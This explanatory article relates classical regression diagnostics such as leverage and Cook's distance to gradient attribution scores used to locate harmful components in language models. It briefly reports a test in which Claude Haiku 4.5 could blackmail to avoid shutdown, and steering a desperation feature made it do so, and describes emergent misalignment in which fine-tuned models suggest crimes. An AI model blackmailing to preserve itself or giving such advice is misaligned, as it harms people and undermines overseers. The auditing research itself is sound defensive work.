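# Classical regression diagnostics as a guide to finding harmful components inside neural networks

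## Background: fitted lines, network components and the search for harmful ones

Regression diagnostics are procedures for checking a fitted statistical model, especially for finding the few observations that its results depend on. Statisticians developed the best-known ones for linear regression, starting in the 1970s. Safety researchers who look inside neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, have a similar task. A network may contain millions of separable parts, a handful of which may be responsible for a harmful behaviour, and the researchers need a way to rank the parts without removing each one in turn.

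### Fitting a line by least squares

Linear regression with one explanatory variable uses a straight line, y = a + bx, to describe how an outcome y changes with a variable x. Real data almost never lie on one line, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among lines. Least squares picks the line for which the squared vertical gaps between points and line add up to the smallest total. The value on the line is the fitted value, and the gap between the observed and the fitted value is the residual. The rule has an exact solution. With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, the slope is

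b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

and the line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ).

Suppose five patients take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 milligrams of a drug, and their pain scores fall by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 points. The fitted line has a slope of 1. If a clerk mistakenly records the 10-point fall as 1, the slope becomes −0.08, and the drug appears to do nothing.

| Dose (mg) | Recorded fall | Fitted value | Residual | Slope without this patient |
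|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.44 | −1.44 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.36 | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.28 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.80 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.72 | −0.72 | 1.00 |

One record can do this partly because the errors are squared. The old line would miss the last patient by 9, which would add 81 to the sum of squared errors, while the nearly flat line has a sum of only 6.48 over all five patients. The patient's position on the dose axis also matters. The slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, in which each outcome has the weight (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The average dose is 4, so the patient on 4 milligrams has a weight of zero and the patient on 10 has a weight of 0.12. An error of 9 points in that last record therefore lowers the slope by 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, from 1 to −0.08.

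The residuals are a poor guide to the faulty record here. The largest belongs to the patient on 4 milligrams, whose record is correct and whose removal does not change the slope. The faulty record has a residual less than half that size because it has pulled the fitted line towards itself. Statisticians devised leverage and Cook's distance to catch such cases. Leverage measures how strongly an observation pulls its own fitted value, and Cook's distance combines that pull with the residual.

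### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results on. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a long list of activations for every token at every layer, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that these lists carry rich information about the computation but are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

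A component is any part of the network that a researcher can score and remove separately. The most obvious is a single neuron, which is one unit in a layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output the word "John", whether the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer. An attention head is a larger component that moves information between tokens, for instance from a name to a later pronoun that stands for it.

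A component can also be a direction. Suppose a layer has just two activations, 3 and 1, which we can plot as the point (3, 1). The point's projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), or how far it extends along that direction, is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers call a direction a concept direction when the projection onto it appears to track something a person can name, such as flattery or French. One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Given the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, a linear probe finds the direction that best separates the two groups. A good separation does not establish that the network uses the direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

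A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds directions without labels. It is a small extra network that rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises the weights so that nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent, or often a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and an auditor has no latents to score for anything in the remainder.

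Researchers have not settled which components suit this work best. They moved away from neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used gradients to locate about 100 neurons that are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The statistical questions are much the same whichever component the auditor picks.

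### Changing activations to test for a cause

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. Ablation sets the component's activation to zero or to a reference value and leaves the weights unchanged. In the two-number example, ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) to zero means subtracting 2.6 times that direction, which turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08). Mean ablation makes a smaller change here. If the projection averages 0.6 over ordinary text, the researcher subtracts 2 times the direction, which lowers the projection to 0.6 and turns (3, 1) into (1.8, −0.6).

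Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. A researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", stores one activation, and inserts it while the model processes the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the relevant information. Steering adds a positive or negative multiple of a direction, which can push a component well beyond its normal range. Adding twice (0.6, 0.8) to the example gives (4.2, 2.6).

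Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small case that required such a test. When the prompt asks for the colour of grass, two features are active at the same token, and both fire on the word "green" and favour green-related output words. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect, because it feeds parts of the network that write colours as hexadecimal codes. When the prompt instead asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changes the answer to the code for blue, so whether a component is a cause depends on the prompt as well as the component.

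A gradient is a kind of evidence that takes less computation to obtain. It is the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes by a very small amount. If raising a projection by 0.1 raises the log-probability of some reply by 0.05, the gradient is 0.5. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation.

### What an audit asks

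In a safety audit of a network's internals, auditors start from a behaviour that someone has observed or fears and look for the components that cause it. The difficulty is usually that many components are plausible causes. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where it could use evidence of an affair to prevent its own shutdown, and the model normally refused to blackmail. The researchers looked for features that might cause it to blackmail and found several related to desperation. Steering on one of these features made the model blackmail, while steering on the others had no effect.

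Descriptions of the candidates would have been weak evidence of what they do. In a separate test, the same researchers assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt, and had a language model rank them. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always comes first and random ordering gives 0.5, the ranking scored 0.457 when the model saw only the texts that most activate each feature. The score improved to 0.355 when it also saw descriptions of each feature's output words and connections to later features. The sample is small, but it shows a clear gap between what a feature looks like and what it does.

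Audit methods are usually tested on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers graded replies to 44 prompts, counting a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly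 more of it than cartoonishly wrong advice.

This setup appeals to people developing methods because the harmful training is known, the behaviour is measurable, and the model from before the fine-tuning is available as a reference. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses that reference to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base version. An auditor investigating a misbehaving model outside a research setting may have no earlier, harmless version for comparison.

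Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from decomposing whole models towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. This work includes monitors that inspect activations and forensic investigations of models' misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift by December 2025, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

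### Why auditors turn to gradients

The direct way to answer the audit question is to ablate every component and record what happens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* why they could not do this. Their SAEs typically have two million latents, and each ablation needs its own run of the model. They studied emergent misalignment with 35 pairs of replies, each pair containing one misaligned and one acceptable reply to the same prompt. Ablating every latent for each of the 70 replies would take 140 million runs to investigate one behaviour in one model. Sparsity reduces the number of latents to test, but at 300 active latents per token, a 50-token prompt can still involve up to 15,000. Testing every pair of latents is infeasible, since two million latents form about two trillion pairs.

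Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by filtering the latents first. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose after the harmful fine-tuning, kept 1,000, steered the model with each of those, and ended with the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a latent for a "toxic persona". The filter is the weak point, because a large rise in activation need not mean that a latent causes the behaviour, and a latent that does cause it may have risen too little to make the list. The filter also requires access to the model from both before and after the fine-tuning.

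Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced it with an attribution score, which estimates the effect of removing a latent by multiplying the gradient by how far ablation would move the activation. The method needs only the misaligned model, and one forward and one backward pass for each of the 70 replies are enough to score all the latents. They then steered with each of the 100 latents whose scores differed most between misaligned and acceptable replies, and compared the results with those for the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

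That is good evidence that the score finds useful candidates, but weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of removing them, because steering a latent by an adjustable amount is a different intervention from setting it to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the estimate is decent only where the gradient stays nearly constant between the current value and the reference.

Like the statistician, the auditor has many items, computes a quick-to-compute score for each while all the others are still in place, and uses that score to predict what removing the item would do. In the drug trial, that score was the residual, and it identified the wrong patient. The two situations are only analogous, and they differ in an important way. When a statistician deletes a patient, least squares fits a new line to those who remain, whereas ablation leaves every other weight in the network unchanged.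 In both settings, though, a score can be accurate for one removal and still mislead about two, because the effect of removing an item depends on what else is present. Statisticians call the resulting problems masking, swamping and collinearity.

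## Residual, leverage and influence

A residual can fail to reveal a faulty record, as in the drug trial, so statisticians also use leverage and influence. Leverage is how strongly an observation affects its own fitted value. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the explanatory variables. Influence is how much a result changes when the analyst deletes the observation and refits the model.

Most of the standard measures date from the 1970s. In 1974, Frank Hampel published the influence function, which uses a derivative where later measures use deletion. Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) proposed the measure now called Cook's distance. Welsch and Kuh's working paper *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (1977) includes two other deletion measures, DFBETAS and DFFITS. Analysts now usually cite the 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*, by David Belsley, Kuh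 and Welsch, for both.

### One outlier among eleven points

Suppose a dataset has five points at (1, −1), five at (−1, 1) and one at (10, 10), and the analyst fits a line through the origin, y = bx. The least-squares slope is b = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². Without the outlier at (10, 10), the slope is −10/10 = −1, and the line fits the other ten points exactly. Adding the outlier reverses the slope's sign, changing it to 90/110 ≈ 0.818.

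The residuals don't reveal this, because all eleven have the same magnitude. At x = 1 the fitted value is 0.82 and the outcome is −1, so the residual is −1.82. At x = −1 the residual is 1.82. At the outlier, x = 10, the fitted value is 8.18 and the outcome is 10, so the residual is also 1.82.

The tie occurs because, for a line through the origin, the least-squares slope makes Σxᵢrᵢ = 0, where rᵢ is the residual of point i. Each residual is thus weighted by its point's x-value. The outlier contributes 10 × 1.82 = 18.2 to the sum, and the ten ordinary points balance it by contributing −1.82 each.

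A more extreme outlier is even harder to detect from its residual. If it moves to (100, 100), the slope becomes 0.998, the outlier's residual shrinks to 0.20 and the ordinary points' residuals grow to 2.00. An analyst who discarded the points with the largest residuals would remove the ten good points first. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1, added one point with both coordinates equal to a million, and got a fitted slope of nearly 1.

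### Leverage and the hat matrix

Leverage comes from writing the fitted values as weighted sums of the outcomes. Let X be a table with one row per observation and one column per coefficient, and let y be the column of outcomes. The least-squares coefficients are b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Xb = Hy, with H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

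H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ. Hoaglin and Welsch credit the name to John Tukey in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (1978). The entry hᵢⱼ of H is the weight of outcome j in fitted value i. The leverage of observation i, written hᵢ, is the diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, the weight of outcome i in its own fitted value.

For a line through the origin, hᵢ = xᵢ² / Σxₖ². The outlier has a leverage of 100/110 = 0.909, and each ordinary point has 1/110 = 0.009. Any change in the outlier's outcome therefore changes its fitted value by about nine tenths as much. For example, raising the outcome from 10 to 11 raises the slope to 100/110 = 0.909 and the fitted value at x = 10 from 8.18 to 9.09, a rise of 0.909.

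The limits of 0 and 1 come from the geometry of H, which projects the outcomes onto the set of values that the model can fit. Projecting twice changes nothing, so HH = H, and H is also symmetric. Together these facts give

hᵢ = hᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼ²

Hence hᵢ is at least as large as its square, so it must lie between 0 and 1. If an observation's leverage is 1, the model fits it exactly, whatever its outcome, and in effect uses a whole coefficient to do so. If its leverage is 0, its outcome has no effect on any fitted value. This happens at x = 0 when the line must pass through the origin.

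The leverages add up to p, the number of coefficients, so their average over n observations is p/n. Here p = 1, and the outlier has 91% of the total. If the line has an intercept, the formula is hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xₖ − x̄)². In the drug trial, this gives 0.92 for the patient on 10 milligrams. The patient on the average dose has a leverage of 0.20, the lowest possible value with five observations.

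A plot shows the high-leverage points at once when there is one explanatory variable, but it may not when there are several, because a point can combine ordinary values in an unusual way. Hoaglin and Welsch work through data on ten wooden beams, with strength as the outcome and specific gravity and moisture content as explanatory variables. Beam 4 is both light and dry, while the other light beams are moist. Its leverage is 0.604, twice the average of 0.3, although it is not the extreme case on either variable. Leverage also depends on direction as well as distance from the centre. A point that is far out in a direction where the data vary little has more leverage than one equally far out where they vary a lot.

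Leverage is limited as a diagnostic because H does not depend on the outcomes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out that the leverages would be the same whether the outcome was economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. A wrong outcome at a high-leverage point would badly damage the fit, but the outcome there may be correct.

### Studentized residuals

Leverage also explains why raw residuals are not comparable with one another. If the errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the residual of observation i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ). The model fits high-leverage points closely, so a residual that would be unremarkable elsewhere is surprising there. The studentized residual divides by the expected size:

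tᵢ = rᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ)), with s² = Σrₖ² / (n − p)

In the eleven-point dataset, s² is 36.4/10 = 3.64 and s is 1.91. The raw residuals are all 1.82 in size, but the outlier's studentized residual is 1.82 / (1.91 × 0.302) = 3.16, while those of the other points are 0.96 in size.

The deleted residual is the gap between an observation and the line fitted without it, and it equals rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The outlier's ordinary residual is 1.82, but its deleted residual is 1.82/0.0909 = 20, eleven times as large. This matches a direct calculation, since the line through the other ten points predicts −10 at x = 10 and the outcome is 10.

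"Studentized" can refer to two statistics. Cook's version is the one above, sometimes called internally studentized. Hoaglin and Welsch replace s with s₍ᵢ₎, which they estimate without observation i, so that an outlier cannot inflate the estimate used to scale its own residual. This external version follows a t distribution if the errors are normal. The internal version cannot exceed √(n − p), which is √10 = 3.16 here, and the outlier reaches that limit. Its external value is infinite because the other ten points lie exactly on a line, which makes s₍ᵢ₎ zero. Real data have some scatter, so the value is finite.

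### Influence by deletion

Neither leverage nor a studentized residual measures how far the slope would move, but a short calculation shows how they determine it. Write S for Σxₖ². Since Σxₖyₖ = bS and yᵢ = bxᵢ + rᵢ, the slope without observation i is

b₍ᵢ₎ = (bS − bxᵢ² − xᵢrᵢ) / (S − xᵢ²) = b − xᵢrᵢ / (S − xᵢ²)

The remaining sum of squares, S − xᵢ², equals S(1 − hᵢ), and so

b − b₍ᵢ₎ = xᵢrᵢ / (S(1 − hᵢ))

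For the outlier, the change is 10 × 1.82 / (110 × 0.0909) = 1.82, which is the difference between 0.818 and −1. (It matches the residual only by coincidence.) For an ordinary point, the change is only 0.017 in size. The formula for several variables is b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where xᵢ is now the observation's row of X written as a column. The analyst can therefore use one fit to find the exact effect of deleting any single observation, without running n more regressions.

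The change in coefficient j is the DFBETA of observation i for that coefficient. Its size depends on the units of measurement, so Welsch and Kuh divide it by an estimate of the coefficient's standard error:

DFBETASᵢⱼ = (bⱼ − b₍ᵢ₎ⱼ) / (s₍ᵢ₎√Cⱼⱼ)

Here Cⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of (X′X)⁻¹. DFFITS measures the change in the observation's own fitted value, hᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), in standard-error units:

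DFFITSᵢ = hᵢrᵢ / ((1 − hᵢ) s₍ᵢ₎√hᵢ)

DFFITS simplifies to the externally studentized residual times √(hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)). DFBETAS is useful to an analyst who cares about one coefficient, such as the effect of a drug, while DFFITS is useful to one who cares about predictions. In the eleven-point dataset, DFFITS has an absolute value of 0.09 for each ordinary point. It is infinite for the outlier, again because s₍ᵢ₎ is zero.

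Cook's distance summarises the change in all the fitted values together. It adds up the squared changes and divides by ps². Deleting the outlier moves the fitted value of each ordinary point by 1.82 and its own by 18.2, so the squared changes total 364, and 364/3.64 = 100. The same number follows from the residual and leverage:

Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢ / (ps²(1 − hᵢ)²) = (tᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

The second form shows the two ingredients separately. For the outlier, tᵢ² is 10 and hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is also 10.

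| | Each ordinary point | Outlier at (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of residual | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Leverage | 0.009 | 0.909 |
| Size of deleted residual | 1.83 | 20 |
| Size of studentized residual (internal) | 0.96 | 3.16 |
| Slope after deletion | 0.835 | −1 |
| Cook's distance | 0.008 | 100 |

A point with a large residual can also have very little influence. If the ten ordinary points stay where they are and the outlier moves to (0.1, 10), at the same height but close to zero on the x-axis, its residual rises to 10.09, more than five times its previous value. Its studentized residual is still 3.16, but its leverage is 0.001. The slope is −0.90 with this point and −1 without it, and Cook's distance falls from 100 to 0.01.

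Cook's distance measures change relative to the noise in the data, and the ten ordinary points have no noise. Any point at x = 10 that is off their line therefore gives a distance of 100, even (10, −9), which moves the slope only from −1 to −0.91. The unscaled change in the slope is a useful check on a large Cook's distance.

Cook illustrated his measure with four hypothetical points whose studentized residuals are 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and whose leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All four have the same Cook's distance, though it comes mainly from high leverage at the first point and from a large residual at the last. He recommended printing the components next to the combined figure.

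His analysis of a well-known dataset on American employment from 1947 to 1962 shows that the distinction matters in practice. The year with the largest studentized residual is 1956, at 1.83, and the year with the most leverage is 1962. But the year with the largest Cook's distance, 0.61, is 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, which ranks only third by studentized residual and second by leverage. Cook's distance is 0.47 for 1962 and 0.23 for 1956.

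The wooden beams show the same pattern. Beam 6 has the largest raw residual in absolute value, 0.450, compared with 0.444 for beam 1 and only 0.167 for beam 4. Hoaglin and Welsch found that removing beam 1 or beam 4 shifts each coefficient by roughly 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors, and that removing beam 6 has about a quarter of that effect. Cook's distances calculated from their figures are 1.07 for beam 1, 0.47 for beam 4 and 0.18 for beam 6. In the drug trial, the misrecorded patient has a Cook's distance of 17.3, and the patient with the largest residual has a distance of 0.23.

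Statisticians disagree about whether to combine leverage and residuals into a single score. Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to look at leverage and studentized residuals separately, because a single score hides why a point stands out. In *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* (1986), Chatterjee and Hadi called the number of competing scores bewildering. They worked out how the scores relate to one another and concluded that three of them, with some graphs, are enough.

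These formulas apply exactly to a linear probe fitted to a network's activations by least squares. Such a probe is an ordinary regression, so each of its training examples has a leverage and a Cook's distance as defined above. If the probe uses logistic regression, the deletion formulas are approximations because the fitting is iterative, as the University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* explains. For the network's components, the parallel is only an analogy, because the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) comes from refitting, and ablation removes a component without refitting.

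### Good and bad leverage points

A high-leverage point does harm only when its outcome disagrees with the trend in the rest of the data. In a slightly more realistic version of the dataset, the five outcomes at x = 1 are −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, and those at x = −1 are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The slope of these ten points is still −1, but they now have some scatter, so every measure is finite. The table shows the effect of adding each of three possible eleventh points. DFBETAS and DFFITS are equal for these points because there is only one coefficient.

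| Eleventh point | Leverage | Residual | Slope | Standard error of slope | DFFITS | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −1.00 | 0.24 | – | – |
| (10, 10) | 0.909 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 25.6 | 87.9 |
| (10, −10) | 0.909 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 10) | 0.001 | 10.09 | −0.90 | 1.03 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The points at (10, 10) and (10, −10) have the same leverage but very different effects on the fit. The point at (10, −10) falls exactly on the trend, so it doesn't change the slope, and it cuts the slope's standard error by more than two thirds. Deleting it because of its leverage would remove the most informative observation in the dataset. The point at (10, 10) reverses the slope, but the usual summary statistics do not reveal the error. The standard error falls slightly, and the wrong slope looks highly significant, at more than four standard errors from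 zero. Four of the ordinary points have larger residuals than the outlier.

SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* calls the two cases good and bad leverage points, the usual names, which come from Peter Rousseeuw and Bert van Zomeren's 1990 work. Good leverage points lie close to the regression plane and make the coefficients more precise, while bad ones lie far from it. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture has a similar example with an ordinary intercept. The line fitted to the main cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point that is extreme on both axes but follows the trend changes the slope to 2.00, while adding one that is unremarkable on both axes but breaks the trend lowers it to 1.69.

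An outlier with low leverage can still do harm. The point at (0.1, 10) moves the slope by only 0.10, but its large residual inflates s, which raises the slope's standard error from 0.24 to 1.03. The analyst would still get roughly the right slope but could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Observations with high influence can be valuable too. *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) approximated Cook's distance for a malware detector with more than two million training files. Deleting about 10% of the files at random lowered its accuracy from 99.47% to 99.45%. Deleting the same number of files with high influence scores lowered it to 90.24%, so as a group those files were helping the model. They were also especially likely to be mislabeled, and the researchers found previously unidentified malware by inspecting the most influential ones.

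Telling good leverage points from bad ones requires a line that the suspect point has not already pulled towards itself. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren therefore took their residuals from a robust regression, in which a minority of outliers cannot shift the fit far. They plotted these residuals against a robust measure of each point's distance from the bulk of the data in the explanatory variables. The point at (10, 10) misses the least-squares line by only 1.82 and could be mistaken for a good leverage point, but it misses the line fitted to the other ten points by 20.

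## Gradient scores for components and their regression counterparts

Neural networks have no equivalent of the exact deletion formula for least squares, so auditors use a gradient to estimate the effect of removing a component. Like a classical estimate, theirs multiplies the rate of change at the current point by the size of the step that removal takes. But removal in a neural network treats the rest of the model differently than removal in regression does, and many classical results depend on that treatment.

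### Deriving the attribution score

Suppose a language model has given a harmful reply, and an auditor wants to know how much one SAE latent contributed to it. Write a for the list of activations at one token of the prompt, d for the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and ā for the average activations over a large sample of text. The latent's projection is a·d, and its reference value is ā·d. Let L be the loss on the reply, which is minus its log-probability, so a higher loss means a less likely reply. Mean ablation moves the projection to its reference value, and the exact effect is

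ΔL = L(projection set to ā·d) − L(projection left at a·d)

The gradient avoids a separate run of the model for every latent. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activations. Moving the activations a short distance s along d changes the loss by about s(g·d). Ablation moves them by (ā − a)·d, and so

ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The right-hand side is the attribution score that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used, averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

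In the earlier two-number example, the activations were (3, 1), the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the projection was 2.6, with an average of 0.6. If the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, −0.4), then g·d is −0.5, and raising the projection by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.05. Ablation lowers the projection by 2, from 2.6 to its average of 0.6, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The auditor would predict that removing the latent raises the loss by 1, which makes the reply about 2.7 times less likely. A positive score means that the latent was supporting the reply. The prediction is exact if the loss changes at a constant rate throughout the step. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error in other cases to curvature.

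A latent needs both factors to score highly. The score is zero for a latent at its average activation, even if the loss is very sensitive to it, and for a very active latent that has no effect on the reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this to distinguish attribution from ranking by gradient alone, which finds latents that could bring about a given reply whether or not they were active. Attribution also requires the latent to have been active, so they recommend scoring replies that the model itself produced. A latent with one large factor and a score of zero loosely resembles the point at (10, −10) in the eleven-point dataset, which had high leverage but no influence because its residual was zero.

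The score also depends on the reference. If the reference is zero instead of the average, the same latent's score is 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3. The reference can also come from a second prompt on which the behaviour does not occur. The score then estimates the effect of activation patching, and researchers call this attribution patching. If the projection is also 2.6 on that prompt, the score is zero, however much the latent matters to both replies.

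Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. They then patch the components individually, starting with the largest scores, and discard the false positives. This step cannot recover a component whose score was wrongly close to zero. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component's opposite effects on different prompts do not cancel out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the signs, which suits a search for latents that push consistently towards one behaviour.

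### OpenAI's search for misaligned latents

A latent can score high on a harmful reply without causing the harm, because it may support the reply's topic, language or style instead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore scored every latent on both replies in a pair, one that showed the behaviour and one that did not, and subtracted the second score from the first. Suppose a latent for medical vocabulary scores 1.0 on a harmful reply and 0.9 on an acceptable one, while a latent for outrage scores 0.6 and −0.2. The medical latent scores higher on the harmful reply, but its difference is only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the outrage latent.

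The prompt is the same in both halves of a pair, and so are the activations being scored. Only the gradient differs. The difference is therefore

−((g₁ − g₂)·d)((a − ā)·d)

where g₁ is the gradient for the harmful reply and g₂ the gradient for the acceptable one. This is itself an attribution score, and it estimates how far the latent tilted the model towards one reply over the other. It covers activations on the prompt alone, so a latent that becomes active only partway through the reply contributes nothing to it.

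The 35 pairs described earlier came from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Many of the latents with the largest differences were closest to output words such as "murdering", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". Dupre la Tour and Mossing also collected 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They again compared steering with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, and attribution again did better. In both cases they either suppressed a latent in the misaligned model or added it to a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the new replies. They expect attribution's lead to widen after broader fine-tuning, which would change the activations of many latents unrelated to the problem.

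One latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of all the latents on either list, it also had the strongest steering effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The output words closest to it include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the texts that most activate it as long-form political argument, and the replies produced by steering with it as provocative and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

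This is a good result for the score, because the top of the ranking held up on two behaviours that seem to have little in common. But steering is an indirect test of the score. OpenAI's companion study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used a push of fixed size at every token, 0.4 times the typical length of the activation list. The size of the push did not depend on how active the latent was, so a ranking by gradient alone might do just as well on the test. A more direct check would be to ablate the top 100 latents one at a time on the 70 replies of the health case, which would take only 7,000 runs, and compare the change in loss with the score.

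Activation differences were also useful in the companion study. Among the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice, the study found several that realigned the model when restored. The latent with the largest fall responds to explanatory, instructional text. Steering it upwards brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model that OpenAI tested, without making the replies incoherent.

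A mean reference can in principle detect such a latent. Suppose its projection has dropped to 0.1, its average is 0.6, and raising it would make the harmful reply less likely, with g·d = 0.5. The score is −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is positive because ablation would restore the latent to its average. The score with a zero reference is −0.05, which has the wrong sign for the auditor's purpose. Even the mean may be too low, because this latent is most active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and its average over general text could be far below its normal level in a chat.

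### Rows, columns and refitting

A training example is like an observation, or a row in a regression table, because it influences the network's weights during training. A component is like an explanatory variable, or a column, because its value varies across inputs and the fixed weights turn that value into an effect on the output.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring training data and methods for scoring components differ mainly in what they score. Both kinds of method remove the item, use a gradient, or fit a linear approximation. Their classification puts leave-one-out deletion next to activation patching, and influence functions next to attribution patching. This describes the techniques fairly, but it pairs methods that leave the model in different states,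 because deleting a training example requires retraining while patching a component leaves the weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data methods act through training and component methods act at test time, and they mention the opposing view that the fields gain from developing separately.

The attribution formula is exact for columns in a linear model. If the fitted value is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, then setting x₁ to its mean changes the fitted value by −b₁(x₁ − x̄₁). The gradient is b₁ and the distance from the reference is x₁ − x̄₁, so the score on the fitted value equals the true effect.

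When variables are correlated, deleting a column and refitting gives a different answer from setting that variable to its mean in the fixed model. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) derives the difference for linear models. If x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, setting x₁ to its mean raises the average squared error by 1. Dropping x₁ and refitting raises it by only 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9 that is 0.19, because the coefficient of x₂ goes from 1 to 1.9 and makes up for most of the loss.

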